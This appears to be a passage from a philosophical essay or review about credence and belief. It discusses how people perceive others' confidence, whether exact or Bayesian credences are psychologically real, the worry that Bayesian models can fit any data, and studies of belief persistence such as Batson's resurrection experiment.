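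Adam Bricker's *I hear you feel confident* surveys experiments on how we track other people's minds. If Lucy can see three bananas on a table, we infer from what is visible from her position that she believes there are three. We judge how confident she is partly by her voice, since a falling pitch suggests confidence and a rising pitch suggests doubt. Listeners can hear confidence even in nonsense syllables. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain, and some with Parkinson's disease, have trouble hearing both confidence and emotion in speech. Bricker takes this as evidence that credence itself has an emotional side that belief lacks.

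Since these experiments measure attributions, Bricker also appeals to ordinary language and introspection to support the step from how we track credence to what it is. That step is open to doubt because the two kinds of cue give us different information. We learn what Lucy's opinion is about from the table, and how firmly she holds it from her voice. We could also judge her confidence by sight, for instance by noticing that a bowl hid part of the table from her, and nobody would conclude that her confidence had then stopped being an emotion.

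Preliminary studies by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, which Jackson describes, also examine our concept of belief. Participants filled in the blank in "John ___ that" followed by a claim for which John had strong evidence. They were more likely to write "believes" if the claim was religious and "thinks" if it was a plain matter of fact. They were also more willing to describe John's attitude in terms of probability when the claim was factual. This suggests that people recognise two kinds of attitude, but they could draw this distinction even if John had only one.

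### Numbers in the head and numbers in the model

Terence Horgan regards it as a myth that people have a numerically exact degree of confidence in nearly everything they understand. In a 2017 paper, he accepts that we are more confident of some things than of others, but thinks exact credences are mostly psychologically unreal. Jackson gives an example that supports this view. However carefully she thinks about it, she won't arrive at a credence of 0.648 that her neighbour has a can of tuna.

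Many cognitive scientists, however, explain perception and movement with models in which the mind does assign probabilities. Rescorla (2024) points out in *Bayesianism* that a brain could do this without containing a list of numbers. The firing of a group of neurons might fix the average and spread of a distribution, or the brain might draw samples, so that the probability of a hypothesis is how often it appears among them.

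This answers the objection that exact credences would have to be written down somewhere. But Horgan's claim and the models could both be right, because his claim is about a person's attitude to propositions such as the one about the tuna, and the models are mostly about processes we can't introspect. Rescorla himself stresses that a person's visual system might follow Bayesian rules even if the person doesn't.

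Philosophers also disagree about whether the probabilities in the successful models are real. *Realists*, including Rescorla, think a model's success is a reason to believe the mind has states and transitions roughly like those it describes. *Instrumentalists* think it shows only that the mind behaves as if it had them. Rescorla's best example concerns people who keep track of their position from their own motion and often walk too far. An older theory held that they add up their speed imperfectly. The Bayesian model assumes that they start with a bias towards judging their speed as slow, which they correct using what they see.

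In a simplified version with invented figures, the visual evidence is four times as precise as the prior expectation, which is centred on a speed of zero. The estimated speed is then 4/5 of the true speed, so you have to walk 50 metres to feel that you have walked 40. If the display becomes harder to see, so that the evidence is only as precise as the expectation, the estimate falls to 1/2 of the true speed and you have to walk 80 metres to feel that you have walked 40. In the real experiment, people overshot more when the display was degraded, which the older theory doesn't predict. The Bayesian model also explains why people stop short of very distant targets.

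Ned Block objects that evolution could produce Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian states. He cites an experiment on pea plants whose roots were split between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and in the variable pot when they were scarce. This would maximize expected utility, given suitable utilities, but nobody thinks that peas have credences. Rescorla answers that responding to real frequencies doesn't require credences, and that no one has a Bayesian model of pea roots that explains several results at once.

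His other argument is that people's estimates shift as their surroundings change. In one study, people walked a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts drifted towards the average distance in that session, even though they received almost no feedback. Realists can say that the prior changed. Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a changing one, and Rescorla is right to ask for a worked-out theory of how. A simple theory can explain this result, since a system that mixed each new distance with a running average of earlier ones would drift in the same way without representing any probabilities. The stronger evidence for realism is that the mixture depends on how reliable the cues are, as in the experiment with the degraded display.

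### Can the models fit anything?

Critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complain that defenders of a Bayesian model can change the prior whenever the model doesn't fit the data. They are right about a single judgement. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a fixed factor, so almost any answer follows from some prior. Defenders have less freedom when one prior has to fit several conditions. In the walking example, the 50 metres fixes the strength of the prior relative to the evidence. If we know from other tests that the poor display makes the evidence a quarter as precise, the model has to predict 80 metres. An observed 55 would count against it, unless its defenders revised the estimate of precision too.

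Models that allow for approximation have more freedom to fit the data, and could be used to explain away any error. For example, when people estimate a quantity after seeing a random number, their answers move towards that number, which looks irrational. Falk Lieder and colleagues showed in 2018 that this would happen if people started from the random number and moved towards the best estimate in a series of samples, but stopped early to save effort. Their proposal can be tested because it also implies that the bias should grow when people are hurried or distracted, and it does.

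Some beliefs persist in ways that are harder for the models to explain. In 1975 Daniel Batson gave fifty high-school students from a church youth programme a made-up article reporting that the resurrection was a fraud. Those who both believed in the divinity of Jesus and accepted the article as true reported stronger belief afterwards than before. Conditionalization rules this out for anyone who sees the article as evidence against the belief.

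In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum explain such cases by a "psychological immune system" that protects beliefs central to a person's sense of self. They think a different process handles ordinary beliefs, which is why few people resist learning that the Nile is longer than the Amazon. They also cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship was about six percentage points higher just before elections, when people have the most information about both sides. This is weaker evidence, since campaigns do more than inform people, and they agree that several factors contribute. Models like Dorst's may explain polarisation caused by attending to one side's evidence, but they don't cover people who accept the opposing evidence and become more confident anyway.

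A Bayesian could suppose that Batson's students expected their faith to be tested, so that for them the article was evidence *for* it. That is possible, but it needs independent evidence. Batson also measured what the students reported believing, and they may have been declaring their loyalty while privately feeling less sure. A test of their choices might have revealed this.

### When a model has failed

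A descriptive model fails if, after its makers fit its parameters to some judgements, it gets wrong other judgements it was meant to cover. Costello and Watts's model requires d to have the same value whether we calculate it from "both + cold only − cold" or as half of the longer combination, apart from any extra noise the model allows for conjunctions. If the two values differed in ways that extra noise couldn't explain, this would count against the model even if people's answers still looked roughly coherent. A model of ordinary belief revision can exclude beliefs bound up with a person's identity, but its makers have to say beforehand which beliefs those are. Otherwise they could exclude any belief after it failed to change.

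People can break a normative model's rules, and even approve of breaking them, without showing that the model is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman gave another group two arguments about Linda, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. About 65% preferred the argument from resemblance. Their preference doesn't count for much against the rule, because the longer description still can't be true unless the shorter one is. The rule requiring certainty in every theorem is harder to defend, because people like Ines, who can't tell which conjectures are theorems, can't follow it.
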